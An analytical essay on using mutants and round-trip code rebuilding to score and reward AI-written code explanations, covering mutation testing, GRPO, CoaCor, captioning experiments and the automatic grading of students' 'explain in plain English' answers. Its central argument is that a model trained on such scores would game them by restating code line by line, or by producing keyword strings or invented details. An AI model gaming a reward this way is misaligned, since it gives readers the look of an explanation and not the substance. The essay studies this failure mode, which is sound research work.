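# Gaming mutation-based rewards for code explanations by restating the code

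## How mutants are used to score an explanation of code

A code explanation describes in plain language what a piece of a program does. Programmers write them as comments, students write them in exams, and large language models now write them on request for developers working with unfamiliar code. The older method of grading an explanation automatically counts the runs of words it shares with a reference written by a human. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, does this. But two good explanations of the same function can share hardly any wording, and *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such measures track human judgement poorly.

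Another method needs no reference text. It makes several slightly altered copies of the program, called mutants, and checks whether someone who has read the explanation can tell the original from the mutants. If the reader can reject every mutant, the explanation is apparently precise enough to identify the program. But a writer can achieve the same precision by restating the source line by line. That restatement scores about as well as any text can, even though a reader who already has the code learns nothing from it.

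### Mutation testing

Mutants come from software testing, where Richard Lipton proposed the idea as a student in 1971 to check how good a program's tests are. A tester takes a program that seems to work, makes copies with one small deliberate change each, and runs the existing tests on every copy. The changes follow fixed rules, called mutation operators, such as swapping a plus for a minus, altering a constant, or deleting a statement. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) sets out the usual terms: a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and a mutant that no test detects "survives" and points to a possible gap in the tests. *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number generated.

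The C function below is deliberately small, and closely follows an exercise from a programming course.

```c
int f(const int *values, int length) {
    int i, x = -1;
    for (i = 0; i < length; i++)
        if (values[i] == 0)
            x = i;
    return x;
}
```

Suppose the only test runs the program on the array [5, 0] and expects 1. A mutant that sets `x` to `i+1` returns 2, so the test kills it. A mutant that breaks out of the loop at the first zero returns 1, which is correct, so it survives. A test detects a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change alters a value there, and that difference reaches the output the test checks. The test does run the second mutant's `break`, but the zero is the last element, so the loop would have ended there anyway.

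Six mutants of this function change its behaviour. For each of them some short array brings out the difference:

| Change in the mutant | Array | Original returns | Mutant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` starts at 0 | [7] | -1 | 0 |
| `==` becomes `!=` | [7] | -1 | 0 |
| the loop starts at 1 | [0] | 0 | -1 |
| the loop stops one element early | [0] | 0 | -1 |
| `x` is set to `i+1` | [0] | 0 | 1 |
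| the loop breaks at the first zero | [0, 0] | 1 | 0 |

A seventh mutant replaces `i < length` with `i != length`. Since `i` starts at 0 and increases by one each time, it always reaches `length` exactly, so the two loops run identically on every permitted input (any array whose length is zero or more). No test can kill such a mutant, which testers call an equivalent mutant. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, note that detecting equivalent mutants is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can do it for all programs. So a mutation score below 100% may mean that the tests are weak, or only that some of the mutants were unkillable.

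Programs can also behave the same while differing in far more than one place, in which case one is an equivalent rewrite of the other. For example, a version of the function that searches backwards from the last element and returns the index of the first zero it meets, or -1 if it meets none, gives the same answer as the original on every input.

### From tests to explanations

To carry the idea over, put an explanation where the test suite was, and add someone to apply it. The listener, a person or a model, reads the explanation, looks at a program and decides whether the program fits. Here are three explanations of the function above:

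- Restatement (29 words): "Set x to -1. Let i run from 0 while i is less than length, adding 1 each time. If values[i] equals 0, set x to i. Return x."
- Relational (16 words): "Returns the index of the last zero in the array, or -1 if there is none."
- Vague (5 words): "Searches the array for zeros."

The word "relational" comes from the SOLO taxonomy, a scale of learning outcomes that teachers use to grade answers. A relational explanation describes what the code achieves as a whole.

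Write $p$ for the original program, $M$ for the set of mutants and $E$ for the explanation. Let $L(E, q)$ be 1 if the listener, having read $E$, accepts program $q$, and 0 if the listener rejects it. The discrimination score is then the share of mutants that the listener rejects:

$$D(E; p, M, L) = \frac{|\{m \in M : L(E, m) = 0\}|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{provided that } L(E, p) = 1.$$

Let $M$ be the set of six behaviour-changing mutants. Given the vague explanation, a careful listener accepts the original and has grounds to reject only the `!=` mutant, which looks for everything except zeros, so the score is 1/6. The relational explanation scores 6/6 because starting `x` at 0 contradicts "-1 if there is none", breaking at the first zero contradicts "last", and the other four mutants return a wrong index for some array. The restatement also scores 6/6.

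"Returns the sum of the array" is a false description of the function, but a listener who believes it will reject all six mutants. The explanation would therefore get full marks if not for the condition on $p$, which leaves it with no score, or a score of zero where the procedure needs a number.

Unlike a test, which can check only what a program returns, a listener can read the program's text. No test can kill the mutant with `i != length`, but a literal-minded listener who has read "while i is less than length" may well reject it.

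### Three ways to question the listener

The formula above describes the simplest design, in which the listener accepts or rejects each program separately. Alternatively, the examiner can shuffle the original in with its mutants and ask the listener to pick the one the explanation describes. The score is then either a hit or a miss, or it depends on how high the listener ranks the original. With six mutants, a listener guessing at random picks the original one time in seven. This line-up needs no separate condition that the listener accept $p$, since picking $p$ counts as accepting it. However, the score is only relative, so a poor description of $p$ still succeeds if it fits the mutants even worse.

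The round trip uses no mutants. The listener writes a new program from the explanation alone, and tests check whether that program behaves like the original. Khatib and colleagues considered and rejected this design for their own study. Their mutations often changed as little as a single comparator, and they feared that noise from regenerating the code would hide whether the summary reflected the change.

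Li and Shin's study is an early example of accept-or-reject with language models, though they aimed to evaluate the model rather than the descriptions. They took their descriptions from HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems in six languages. Each description states a function's purpose, often with a sample call and its result. Given a description and a program, the model had to answer 1 if the code matched "functionally and syntactically", and 2 otherwise. Li and Shin counted a mutant only if the model had accepted the original program. They randomly sampled 2,400 of the 38,018 possible mutants, 100 for each combination of language and mutation operator.

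GPT-3.5 rejected between 20.7% (altered constants) and 51.3% (deleted statements) of the mutants, depending on the type of change. GPT-4 rejected between 81.5% (altered comparisons) and 90.3% (altered arithmetic). Both models are now outdated, but the results are still relevant to the score. GPT-4's results show that a text can rule out more than four mutants in five by describing the code's purpose, without following the code line by line. The score also depends heavily on which model reads the text, since the average rejection rates of the two models differed by 51.1 percentage points on the same descriptions and mutants.

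When Li and Shin added one worked example to the prompt, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 33 to about 85. I wouldn't credit all of that increase to better reading, because the example was itself a mismatch and may have made the model more likely to answer 2.

The formula also doesn't penalize a listener that rejects code too readily, because it excludes the originals that the listener wrongly rejects. Two explanations can therefore be compared only if the same listener judged both with the same instructions.

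### Whether an explanation changes when the code does

Khatib and colleagues used mutants to test the model that writes the explanation. They gave the model a program with the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", gave it a mutant of that program in a fresh session, and compared the two summaries by hand. A case counted as a success if a human could identify the mutation from the pair of summaries.

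They carried out 624 such evaluations on 62 programs. The first 324 used GPT-4 on 12 synthetic Python programs, which they had built with GPT-4's help to cover four levels of complexity. Accuracy fell from 76.5% for single functions to 33.3% for single classes, 28.4% for systems of several classes and 17.3% for multithreaded systems. The median length was 60 lines for successes and 116 for failures. Neither the type of mutation nor its place in the file made a statistically significant difference. Two of the researchers independently classified these cases and agreed on 96.6%.

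The other 300 evaluations used 50 human-written programs, mostly single functions, with three mutations each. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 summarised the same 150 mutants, and one researcher did the classifying. (OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025; the paper gives January of that year.)

| Mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement removed, repeated or moved | 46.0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic or logical operator changed | 44.0% | 88.0% |
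| Constant or parameter changed | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

In some failures, the model described the usual version of the program instead of the mutant. After a mutation removed `j += 1` from a merge sort, for example, GPT-4's summary still described the index as increasing. In other failures, the summary was too general to reflect the change. One mutant made a lookup function return nothing instead of an index, and neither summary mentioned the return value. Khatib and colleagues count such a pair as a failure even when both summaries are accurate, so their measure, like the discrimination score, penalizes omissions.

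The two measures still differ in what the writer sees. In Khatib and colleagues' procedure, the writer sees the mutant and explains it afresh. For the discrimination score, the writer sees only the original, and the same explanation is used for every mutant. Suppose a model summarises the example function as "Searches the array for zeros", and the mutant with the early `break` as "Searches the array for zeros but wrongly stops at the first". A human can identify the mutation from that pair, so the model passes Khatib and colleagues' test, but the first summary alone would give a listener no reason to reject the mutant. This is plausible, since GPT-5.2 used words such as "bug" or "incorrect" in more than 48% of the cases it caught. The 85.3% is therefore evidence of how closely a model follows the code it is given, but only indirect evidence of how its explanations would score with a listener.

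### The score as a reward

A score that a machine can compute can also train a model. In reinforcement learning the model produces many outputs, a reward function attaches a number to each, and the training procedure makes the outputs with high numbers more probable. One common procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

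$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four explanations of the example function score 1/6, 1/6, 1 and 1, the first two get an advantage of -1 and the last two +1, and training shifts the model towards whatever the last two have in common. The calculation is the same whether those two are relational explanations or restatements. If all four score the same, the group provides no training signal. *AuXSpec* (2026) raises this problem with all-or-nothing rewards, which have zero variance in every group where no attempt passes. Rewarding the share of mutants rejected is finer-grained than an all-or-nothing reward.

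*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a reward of nearly this form, with formal specifications in place of prose. A specification in the verification language Dafny is a logical statement of what a method accepts and what it may return. The verifier first has to prove that the program satisfies the specification, which corresponds to accepting $p$. The specification is then tested on input-output pairs that the program cannot produce, such as 100 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. Half of the reward is for code that parses, compiles and verifies, and the other half is proportional to the share of impossible pairs that the specification rejects. In the paper's example, requiring the result to be "no smaller than any element" rejects one pair in four, and adding that the result must be an element raises the share to three in four.

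Their experiments also show why the condition on $p$ matters. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, removing the reward for verification raised the average share of rejected pairs from 22.24% to 29.42%, but the proportion of specifications verified to hold for the program fell below its level before any reinforcement learning. Prose has no verifier, so the same condition depends on the listener's judgement.

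Other designers have added safeguards too. *MIST-RL* (2026), which rewards a model for writing tests that kill mutants, treats a test as redundant if it kills no new mutants, and applies a penalty that grows exponentially as the sequence of tests gets longer. The staged reward in *AuXSpec* includes a judge that looks for "tautological" specifications, which restate the code in formal language by giving an algorithm for the answer instead of the condition the answer must meet.

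For explanations in words, the line-up has been used as a reward for longer. In *CoaCor*, Yao, Peddamail and Sun (2019) trained a model to annotate SQL snippets and rewarded each annotation by how high a separate retrieval model ranked the right snippet when it used the annotation as a search query. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on, averaged over queries. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, still recommends rewards of this kind for code retrieval, with textual similarity only as a supplement.

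The annotations worked well for search but read poorly. In a test where the right snippet competed with 49 random ones, a search that matched real users' queries against the annotations alone scored 0.523, compared with 0.424 for annotations from a model trained to imitate human ones. For code that averages the difference between two columns, the model produced a string that begins "average avg calculating difference day in access select distinct column value" and later mentions grouping by month, although the code contains no `DISTINCT` and no month. Yao and colleagues said they were not aiming for human-like text, and the doubled "average avg" helped to match differently worded searches.

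Keywords were enough to identify random snippets because these are easy to tell apart by topic. Mutants of one program share its topic, so the same keywords would fit all of them. To score well against mutants, an explanation has to include the details that differ between them.

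## Why a line-by-line restatement earns the top score

The writer of an explanation doesn't know which mutants the listener will see. Any detail might be the one a mutant changes, so the safest explanation includes every detail. A line-by-line restatement does this, and a short argument about sets shows why no true explanation can reliably beat it.

### An explanation as a set of programs

Think of an explanation $E$ as the set of programs that fit it, meaning those that the listener accepts after reading it:

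$$F(E) = \{q : L(E, q) = 1\}$$

The discrimination score is then the share of mutants that lie outside $F(E)$, provided that $p$ lies inside. "Searches the array for zeros" has an enormous set, since it fits every program that looks for zeros, whatever the program does on finding one. Now add a detail $d$ that is true of $p$. A program has to fit both the old text and the new detail, so

$$F(E + d) = F(E) \cap F(d) \subseteq F(E).$$

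Adding a true detail $d$ to an explanation $E$ can remove mutants from the set of programs that fit the explanation, but it can't add any. The original program stays in the set because $d$ is true of it. The score therefore never falls, and it rises whenever some mutant fits $E$ but not $d$.

For the example function and all seven of its mutants, including the equivalent one with `i != length`, the score climbs like this:

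| Detail added | Mutants it newly rules out | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| It searches the array for zeros | `==` becomes `!=` | 1/7 |
| It returns the index of a zero, if there is one | loop starts at 1; loop stops early; `x` set to `i+1` | 4/7 |
| That zero is the last one | loop breaks at the first zero | 5/7 |
| It returns -1 if there is no zero | `x` starts at 0 | 6/7 |
| The loop runs while `i` is less than `length` | `<` becomes `!=` | 7/7 |

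The final detail earns 1/7, exactly as much as the word "last", although it makes no difference to what the function returns.

A writer who keeps adding details ends up restating the code line by line. The set of programs that fit this restatement contains only $p$ and a few programs that the wording can't distinguish from $p$, such as a copy with `i += 1` in place of `i++`. Every mutant changes something in the code, and the restatement covers all of the code, so nearly all mutants fall outside the set, whichever ones the examiner draws. The writer doesn't need to work out what the function is for or which details matter to its behaviour.

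The restatement scores 7/7 with a literal listener, the relational explanation 6/7 and the vague one 1/7. The restatement outscores the relational explanation only on the equivalent mutant, which does exactly what the original program does. The listener rejects this mutant when given the restatement, which earns the point, but correctly sees no difference when given the relational explanation.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a gap of one mutant in seven can have a large effect. Suppose a group contains two restatements scoring 1 and two relational explanations scoring 6/7. The mean is 13/14 and the standard deviation is 1/14, so the restatements get an advantage of +1 and the relational explanations get -1, just as in the earlier group split between 1 and 1/6. One equivalent mutant among the seven is therefore enough for training to penalize a good relational explanation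 as strongly as a bad one.

An empty explanation such as "This is a function" fits all the programs, so the listener rejects nothing and the score is 0/7. A contradictory one, such as "Always returns -1 and never returns -1", fits no program, so the listener rejects all seven mutants and the original. Like a false description, it misses full marks only because of the condition on $p$. The best remaining strategy is to make the set of programs that fit the explanation as small as possible while keeping $p$ in it, which is what a restatement does.

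### When the premises fail

The argument assumes a listener who reads literally and makes no mistakes. A listener who thinks about behaviour might read "while i is less than length", see that `i != length` behaves the same way, and accept the mutant. The restatement then scores 6/7, the same as the relational explanation.

Mistakes by the listener can do more damage. Suppose it misreads one detail in a hundred and rejects $p$ after any misreading. It accepts $p$ with probability $0.99^5 \approx 95\%$ after an explanation with five details, but only $0.99^{60} \approx 55\%$ after one with sixty. A complete restatement of a long program could therefore fail the condition on $p$ almost half the time.

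But not all of the listener's mistakes hurt the restatement. The listener can check a mutant against a restatement just by matching phrases to lines, but it has to work out what the mutant returns to see that an early `break` contradicts "the last zero". Weak listeners are bad at this. GPT-3.5 rejected only about a third of Li and Shin's mutants when it had a description of the program's purpose. I expect a weak listener to favour restatements on short functions and to struggle with them on long ones, though Li and Shin didn't test restatements.

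The argument also assumes that an explanation's length doesn't affect its score. The relational explanation of the example is 13 words shorter than the restatement, so it may score higher despite the lost mutant if the examiner penalizes each word or caps the length.

Finally, the argument assumes that a change to the text counts as a mutant even if the behaviour stays the same. If the examiner removes the equivalent mutant, the relational explanation and the restatement tie at 6/6, but only if the relational explanation is complete. Without "or -1 if there is none", it would drop to 5/6, because the mutant that starts `x` at 0 would also fit the explanation. The restatement includes "Set x to -1" even if its writer hasn't noticed that an array may contain no zeros. So a writer who isn't sure of having covered every case is still better off restating the code.

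### The round trip and the risk of recitation

The round trip rewards restatement because code is easiest to rebuild from a text that gives every line of it. This is true even though the round trip has no mutants and therefore can't penalise an explanation for fitting an equivalent mutant.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, proposed the round trip as a way to test language models without human-written reference answers. They removed a region of code from a file and put a TODO comment in its place, containing the model's own description of the missing code. The same model then had to write the code again. If $W$ is the model as writer, $B$ is the model as builder and $e$ is a description, the score is

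$$\text{RTC}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim W(p)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{q \sim B(e)}\big[\text{sim}(q, p)\big]\Big].$$

Here $\text{sim}(q, p)$ is 1 if the rebuilt program $q$ passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. The two expectations average over the descriptions the model might write and the programs it might build from each. In practice, Allamanis and colleagues sampled three descriptions and built one program from each.

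A builder can sometimes succeed without help. A function called `is_palindrome` needs little explaining, for example. To correct for this, they also measured the lift, which is the score minus what the builder achieves with an uninformative comment $\epsilon$, such as "TODO: Implement.":

$$\text{Lift}(p) = \text{RTC}(p) - \mathbb{E}_{q \sim B(\epsilon)}\big[\text{sim}(q, p)\big].$$

On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the weakest of seven models had a round-trip score of 8.3% and a lift of -0.2%, so its descriptions did not help. The strongest, DeepSeekCoder-33B-Instruct, scored 40.2% with a lift of 30.4%. Allamanis and colleagues compared these scores with pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on the first attempt from a human-written description. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks. The rank correlations were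 0.90 and 0.81, respectively.

These correlations are good evidence that the round trip ranks models by coding ability. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the descriptions, since a model that builds programs well will score higher with any adequate description. They also come from models that nobody had trained on the score.

Allamanis and colleagues limited each description to 128 characters to force models to compress their understanding into a short sentence, and to keep wordier models from gaining an advantage. But the 5,961 code regions in their larger test, taken from 58 open-source Python projects, ranged from 32 to 384 characters. A model could have copied the shorter ones in full without reaching the limit. This may partly explain why they saw "formulaic and unnatural" descriptions, which emphasised low-level operations over the underlying logic, more often on shorter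 snippets.

A restatement is guaranteed the top score only if it leaves nothing out, and one of their examples shows that a partial one can fail. The code kept a count of the items in a sliding window. Gemini Pro's first description went through the operations one at a time but missed the outer `if`, and the code rebuilt from it failed. Its second description said that the oldest element was discarded once the window was full, and the code rebuilt from that passed.

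In another example, from a separate test on code edits, the edit replaced `localhost` with `127.0.0.1`. One description stated only the replacement, while another added that it was "to avoid potential conflicts on a dual-stacked machine". The model rebuilt the edit exactly from both, so giving the reason did not raise the score.

Allamanis and colleagues warned that the writer could ignore its instructions and recite the code, which the builder could then copy back for a perfect score. They thought this unlikely for models with ordinary training, but wrote that it "can arise naturally" if someone trains a model to maximise the score. The lift doesn't prevent this, because it subtracts the same amount whatever the writer produces. A filter could catch verbatim copying by comparing the description with the source, but a restatement in plain English would be harder to catch this way.

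### What trained systems have done

No known published run has trained a model to explain code with mutants or reconstruction as the reward, so the collapse into restatement remains a prediction. Most reinforcement learning on code descriptions has used a different reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* lists several systems that scored descriptions by their overlap with a reference text, and recommends similarity as the main reward for this task. Another survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), describes CoaCor's retrieval reward as a new approach.

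However, the round trip has been used in training as a filter. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) used it to collect descriptions paired with programs in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. One language model described existing code, another wrote code from the description, and the researchers kept a pair only if the two programs were equivalent. They ended up with 3,100 examples from a set of 87,000. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, if the round trip is certain to preserve meaning, then both of its steps do. This supports using the filter to check accuracy, but a line-by-line restatement would also pass. The model that wrote the descriptions was not rewarded for passing, so the filter did not push it towards restating the code.

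CoaCor, the closest case of a model that learned from such a reward, produced strings of keywords instead of restatements. The random competing snippets are probably one reason, and the length limit is another. Yao and colleagues capped each annotation at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average snippet had 60, so an annotation rarely had room to restate its snippet.

Even so, rewarding retrieval and rewarding BLEU had opposite effects. The model trained with the retrieval reward scored 5.60 on BLEU, compared with 10.55 for a model that had only learned to imitate human annotations, but its annotations were more useful for search. Yao and colleagues also trained a model with BLEU itself as the reward. Its BLEU rose to 12.78, but its annotations were less useful for search than the imitation-only model's.

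Researchers have tried this kind of reward more often on image captions. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) is an early example, in which a caption earned a reward for matching its own image better than other images. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, used a line-up of 100 images. For a caption $c$, its image $i$ and a set $D$ of 99 random distractors, the reward was

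$$R(c, i, D) = \log \frac{e^{\text{match}(c,\,i)}}{\sum_{i' \in D \cup \{i\}} e^{\text{match}(c,\,i')}}$$

where $\text{match}$ is the similarity between a text and an image according to CLIP, a model trained on pairs of the two. The reward is highest when the caption fits its own image much better than it fits the others.

Dessì and colleagues started from a model trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with their alt-texts. After the new training, CLIP picked the right image from 100 candidates 94.4% of the time, up from 82.5%. CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, fell from 87.22 to 55.26. The adjectives most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical", while those most typical of the retrained model were "red", "green" and "blue". Dessì and colleagues concluded that the training "undoes the more abstract language" that the model had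 learned. The set argument predicts this shift from general to particular, although the captions stopped well short of listing everything in the picture. They were also capped, at 40 tokens.

The new captions also helped people. Dessì and colleagues asked annotators to pick the right image out of ten similar ones, using only a caption. The annotators succeeded 47.6% of the time with the retrained model's captions, 42.8% with human captions and 36.2% with the original model's captions. The human captions were a weak standard, since they were alt-texts separated from their web pages, but the result is evidence that a discrimination reward doesn't always make text less useful.

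Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, continued this training for 100 epochs instead of 20. Retrieval rose by 7.9% and CIDEr fell by 15.4%. Dessì and colleagues had considered the departure from human captions desirable. Gaur and colleagues agreed only in part, because they found that the captions had also begun to include invented attributes. The line-up doesn't prevent this, since it doesn't penalize a false detail if the right image still comes first. In one of Dessì and colleagues' own examples, the caption wrongly called an avatar a bird, but the annotator still found the right picture because the caption mentioned a pink nose.

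Mutants resemble the original far more closely than random distractors do, so Gaur and colleagues' experiments with groups of similar images are especially relevant. They trained the part of the captioner that processes the image, first against random distractors and then against similar images. Switching to similar images raised accuracy at picking the correct image from three similar ones from 59.3% to 63.1%, but lowered CIDEr from 97.2 to 85.8. But when they started from a model trained on richer captions and also trained its language component, the similar images improved both retrieval and CIDEr. By analogy, a model that already wrote complete relational explanations might have less reason to drift.

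Some rewards have led models to write garbled text. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) used CLIP's similarity score for a caption and its image as the reward, with no distractors. The resulting captions retrieved the right image first 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human captions. But one caption for a picture of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Adding a reward for grammar largely fixed this and lowered retrieval to 35.8%, still above the human captions. A grammar reward wouldn't help against restatement, because a restatement can be grammatical.

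The set argument requires near-identical alternatives, a careful listener and enough room to restate, and none of these systems had all three. A captioner also has no text to copy, whereas someone explaining code always has the source. Models already produce some line-by-line descriptions without any such reward, so training would only have to make them more common. I think a run without a length limit would probably drift toward restatement, but the captioning results suggest that it might also end in keywords or invented details, depending on what the listener overlooks.

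### The defence that a restatement is faithful

An accurate restatement is certainly better than a false summary, and someone could defend the score on the grounds that a restatement is faithful to the code. It contains no invented details, and it can't describe the usual version of a program instead of the actual one, as GPT-4 did with Khatib and colleagues' altered merge sort.

But faithfulness to the text is only useful to a reader who doesn't have the text. Before such a reader sees the explanation, the program could be almost anything, and each detail narrows the possibilities. Dessì and colleagues' annotators were in this position, since they had to find an image without knowing which one it was. So is a model that has to rebuild deleted code. A developer with the function open on the screen already knows which program it is. The set of possibilities is $\{p\}$ from the start, and for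 any true explanation $E$,

$$\{p\} \cap F(E) = \{p\}.$$

No true explanation can narrow that set further, so whatever this reader gains has to be something the discrimination score doesn't measure.

CoaCor gives a small example of annotations helping a reader that already had the code, though the reader was a search model rather than a person. The search model's mean reciprocal rank was 0.529 with the code alone, 0.537 with the imitator's annotations added, and 0.559 with annotations from the model trained with the retrieval reward. The useful annotations contained words that people search with but that the code lacks, such as "difference" for a minus sign between two columns. Restating the sign as "minus" would have been just as faithful but probably less helpful to someone searching for a difference.

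A restatement would help some readers who have the code. Someone who knows Python but not C might need to be told that `i++` adds 1 to `i`. How much the restatement helps them depends on how much of the notation they can't read. A developer who knows C doesn't need that help, and a student can recite the lines of a function without understanding what it does.

Such a developer can gain a conclusion that the code implies but doesn't state. The example function finds the last zero because each new zero overwrites `x` and nothing ends the loop early, but no single line states this. The relational explanation gives the developer that conclusion in one word, whereas after reading the restatement they would still have to trace the loop.

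## What automatic grading of students' explanations shows

Programming teachers ask students to read a function and explain it in words, which is almost the same task a model would have under a mutation-based reward. Some researchers now grade these explanations with a version of the round trip. A language model writes a new function from the student's explanation, and the student gets the mark if that function passes unit tests. This method uses no mutants, but it is the closest thing to a working trial of such a reward.

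### Line-by-line answers and answers about purpose

Teachers call the exercise an "explain in plain English" question. The code is short and its names usually don't reveal its purpose, so the student has to work that out from the code itself. Researchers often grade the answers with the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), which John Biggs and Kevin Collis published in 1982. *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Lister, Simon and colleagues, 2006) describes what its five levels mean for reading code. The answers in the last column are invented examples for the function that returns the index of the last zero.

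| Level | What the answer shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | A serious misconception | "It sets every element to 0." |
| Unistructural | A grasp of some parts of the code | "It looks for zeros." |
| Multistructural | A grasp of all the parts, but not of how they fit together | "It sets x to -1, goes through the array, sets x to i whenever values[i] is 0, and returns x." |
| Relational | A grasp of what the parts achieve together | "It returns the index of the last zero, or -1 if there is none." |
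| Extended abstract | A link to something beyond the task | "Searching backwards would let it stop early." |

A restatement is a multistructural answer. Lister and colleagues analysed 108 students' answers to a final exam question in a first programming course to find out how common such answers are. The question came from a multi-institution study, Whalley, Lister and colleagues' *An Australasian study of reading and comprehension skills in novice programmers* (2006). Its Java code sets a flag to true, then switches it to false whenever an array element is larger than the next. A relational answer had to recognise that the code checks whether the array is sorted. A third of the students gave such an answer, while half described the steps, often line by line. Seven of eight computer science teachers gave the relational answer.

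The instruction "explain in plain English" doesn't specify whether to give the code's purpose or its steps, so a student who understood the purpose might still have described the steps. Lister and colleagues replied that many students gave both, which counted as relational, and that teachers given the same instruction chose the purpose. This isn't conclusive, since teachers know what other teachers look for, but the students' marks on the exam's multiple-choice questions support their reply. About half of the students in the top half on those questions gave a relational answer, while multistructural answers dominated in the lower half.

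Later studies compared explaining code with writing it. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) found a correlation of 0.56 between 38 students' exam marks for the two skills. Marks for explaining code and for working through loops by hand together accounted for 46% of the variance in marks for writing code. The students averaged only 40% on the explanation questions, although a note on the exam paper reminded them that stating the code's purpose would earn more marks than describing each line.

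In *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009) gave four explanation questions to 146 students who had already shown that they knew the basics. Of the 56 students who gave four good explanations, 70% also wrote a good program. Only five students gave no good explanation, and one of them wrote a good program.

These correlations can't show that learning to explain code makes anyone better at writing it, but they give teachers a reason to mark restatements down. A teacher reads the explanation to find out whether the student understands the code, which even a perfect restatement doesn't show.

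### Marking an explanation by rebuilding the code

Marking these answers by hand is slow, which has kept many teachers from using them in large classes. Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, proposed automating the marking with GPT-4. They inserted each student's answer into a fixed prompt that asked for a function doing what the answer described. The prompt also told GPT-4 to write like a beginner, so that students could read the result. They marked an answer correct if the generated function passed every unit test, and incorrect otherwise.

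They tried this on 6,380 answers to 42 questions from past exams in a Python course for students of non-technical subjects. Teaching assistants had already marked the answers by hand. To earn the mark, an answer had to be correct, unambiguous and high-level, which ruled out line-by-line descriptions.

Smith and Zilles measured the agreement between the two kinds of marking with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance,

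$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Smith and Zilles obtained a kappa of 0.58, which is moderate on the usual scale, when GPT-4 wrote one program for each answer. Two graders have this kappa if, for example, they agree on 80% of answers when chance alone would produce 52% agreement. A majority vote over five sampled programs also gave 0.58, and accepting an answer if any of the five passed gave 0.57.

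Most of the disagreements were answers that passed the tests after the human graders had failed them. The clearest cases were functions with a single line, such as this one from the exams:

```python
def foo(lst):
    return sum(lst)/len(lst)
```

A student might answer that the function returns the sum of the list divided by its length. This fails the course's criteria because the student has only translated the line into English and hasn't recognised that it computes an average. But GPT-4 can easily rebuild the function from it, so the answer passes the tests. The same thing happened with functions that return an absolute value, find the larger of two numbers, or check whether one number is a multiple of another.

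Unit tests can detect a false explanation, and often an ambiguous one, because the function rebuilt from it gives wrong results. They can't detect a low-level explanation, because a function rebuilt from a restatement of the code still works. Smith and Zilles suggested adding checks, such as a length limit. They also noted that a teacher with less strict criteria might not mind the leniency.

Agreement was much better on some longer functions. Kappa exceeded 0.8 for one that searches a list for a value and another that adds up a list's positive numbers. Smith and Zilles suggested that such code is too complex to explain line by line, but this is doubtful because a loop of five or six lines is easy to restate.

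A likelier reason is that few students restated the code. Smith and Zilles gave this reason for a function that checks whether a number is even, where agreement was better than on the other one-line functions. They thought this was because students knew the pattern and named it, not because GPT-4 had become better at telling the levels apart. The course had also taught students the grading criteria and set such questions in homework, quizzes and exams, which Smith and Zilles describe as the main limitation of their data. Excessive leniency towards restatements lowers agreement only if students submit them, so high agreement on these answers is weak evidence about how accurately the grader would score a writer who restates every function.

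On a few questions, the tests rejected explanations that the human graders accepted. One function took a string and two further parameters, `y` and `z`, and returned the text between them. The human graders, who could see the code, accepted "Return the substring that is in between y and z". GPT-4 saw only the explanation, so it wrote a function that looked for the letters "y" and "z". A restatement can fail in the same way if it uses names from the source code without saying what they stand for. The writer can easily prevent this by listing the parameters first.

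### Students who wrote for the grader

The students in Smith and Zilles' data had written for human graders. In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, Denny, Prather and colleagues (2024) gave the automatic version to students in an introductory course for engineers, with 889 enrolled, at the University of Auckland. Two lab sessions, two weeks apart, each included four C functions, all named `foo`. One was the last-zero function, in almost the same form as above, so that example is a real exercise with known results.

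Students completed a sentence that began "Create a function foo that...". They then saw the code the model generated and the test results. They could make up to 20 attempts at each function without penalty, and the tasks contributed about 1% of the final mark.

| Lab | Function | Mean attempts | Students who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sum of the numbers from a to b | 2.04 | 98.2% |
| A | Count the even numbers in an array | 1.37 | 99.0% |
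| A | Index of the last zero | 2.18 | 99.8% |
| A | Sum of the positive values | 1.43 | 99.2% |
| B | Reverse a string | 1.65 | 99.6% |
| B | Sum of a row in a 2D array | 2.03 | 98.1% |
| B | Does a string contain a vowel? | 1.49 | 98.1% |
| B | Does a string contain another string? | 2.58 | 96.3% |

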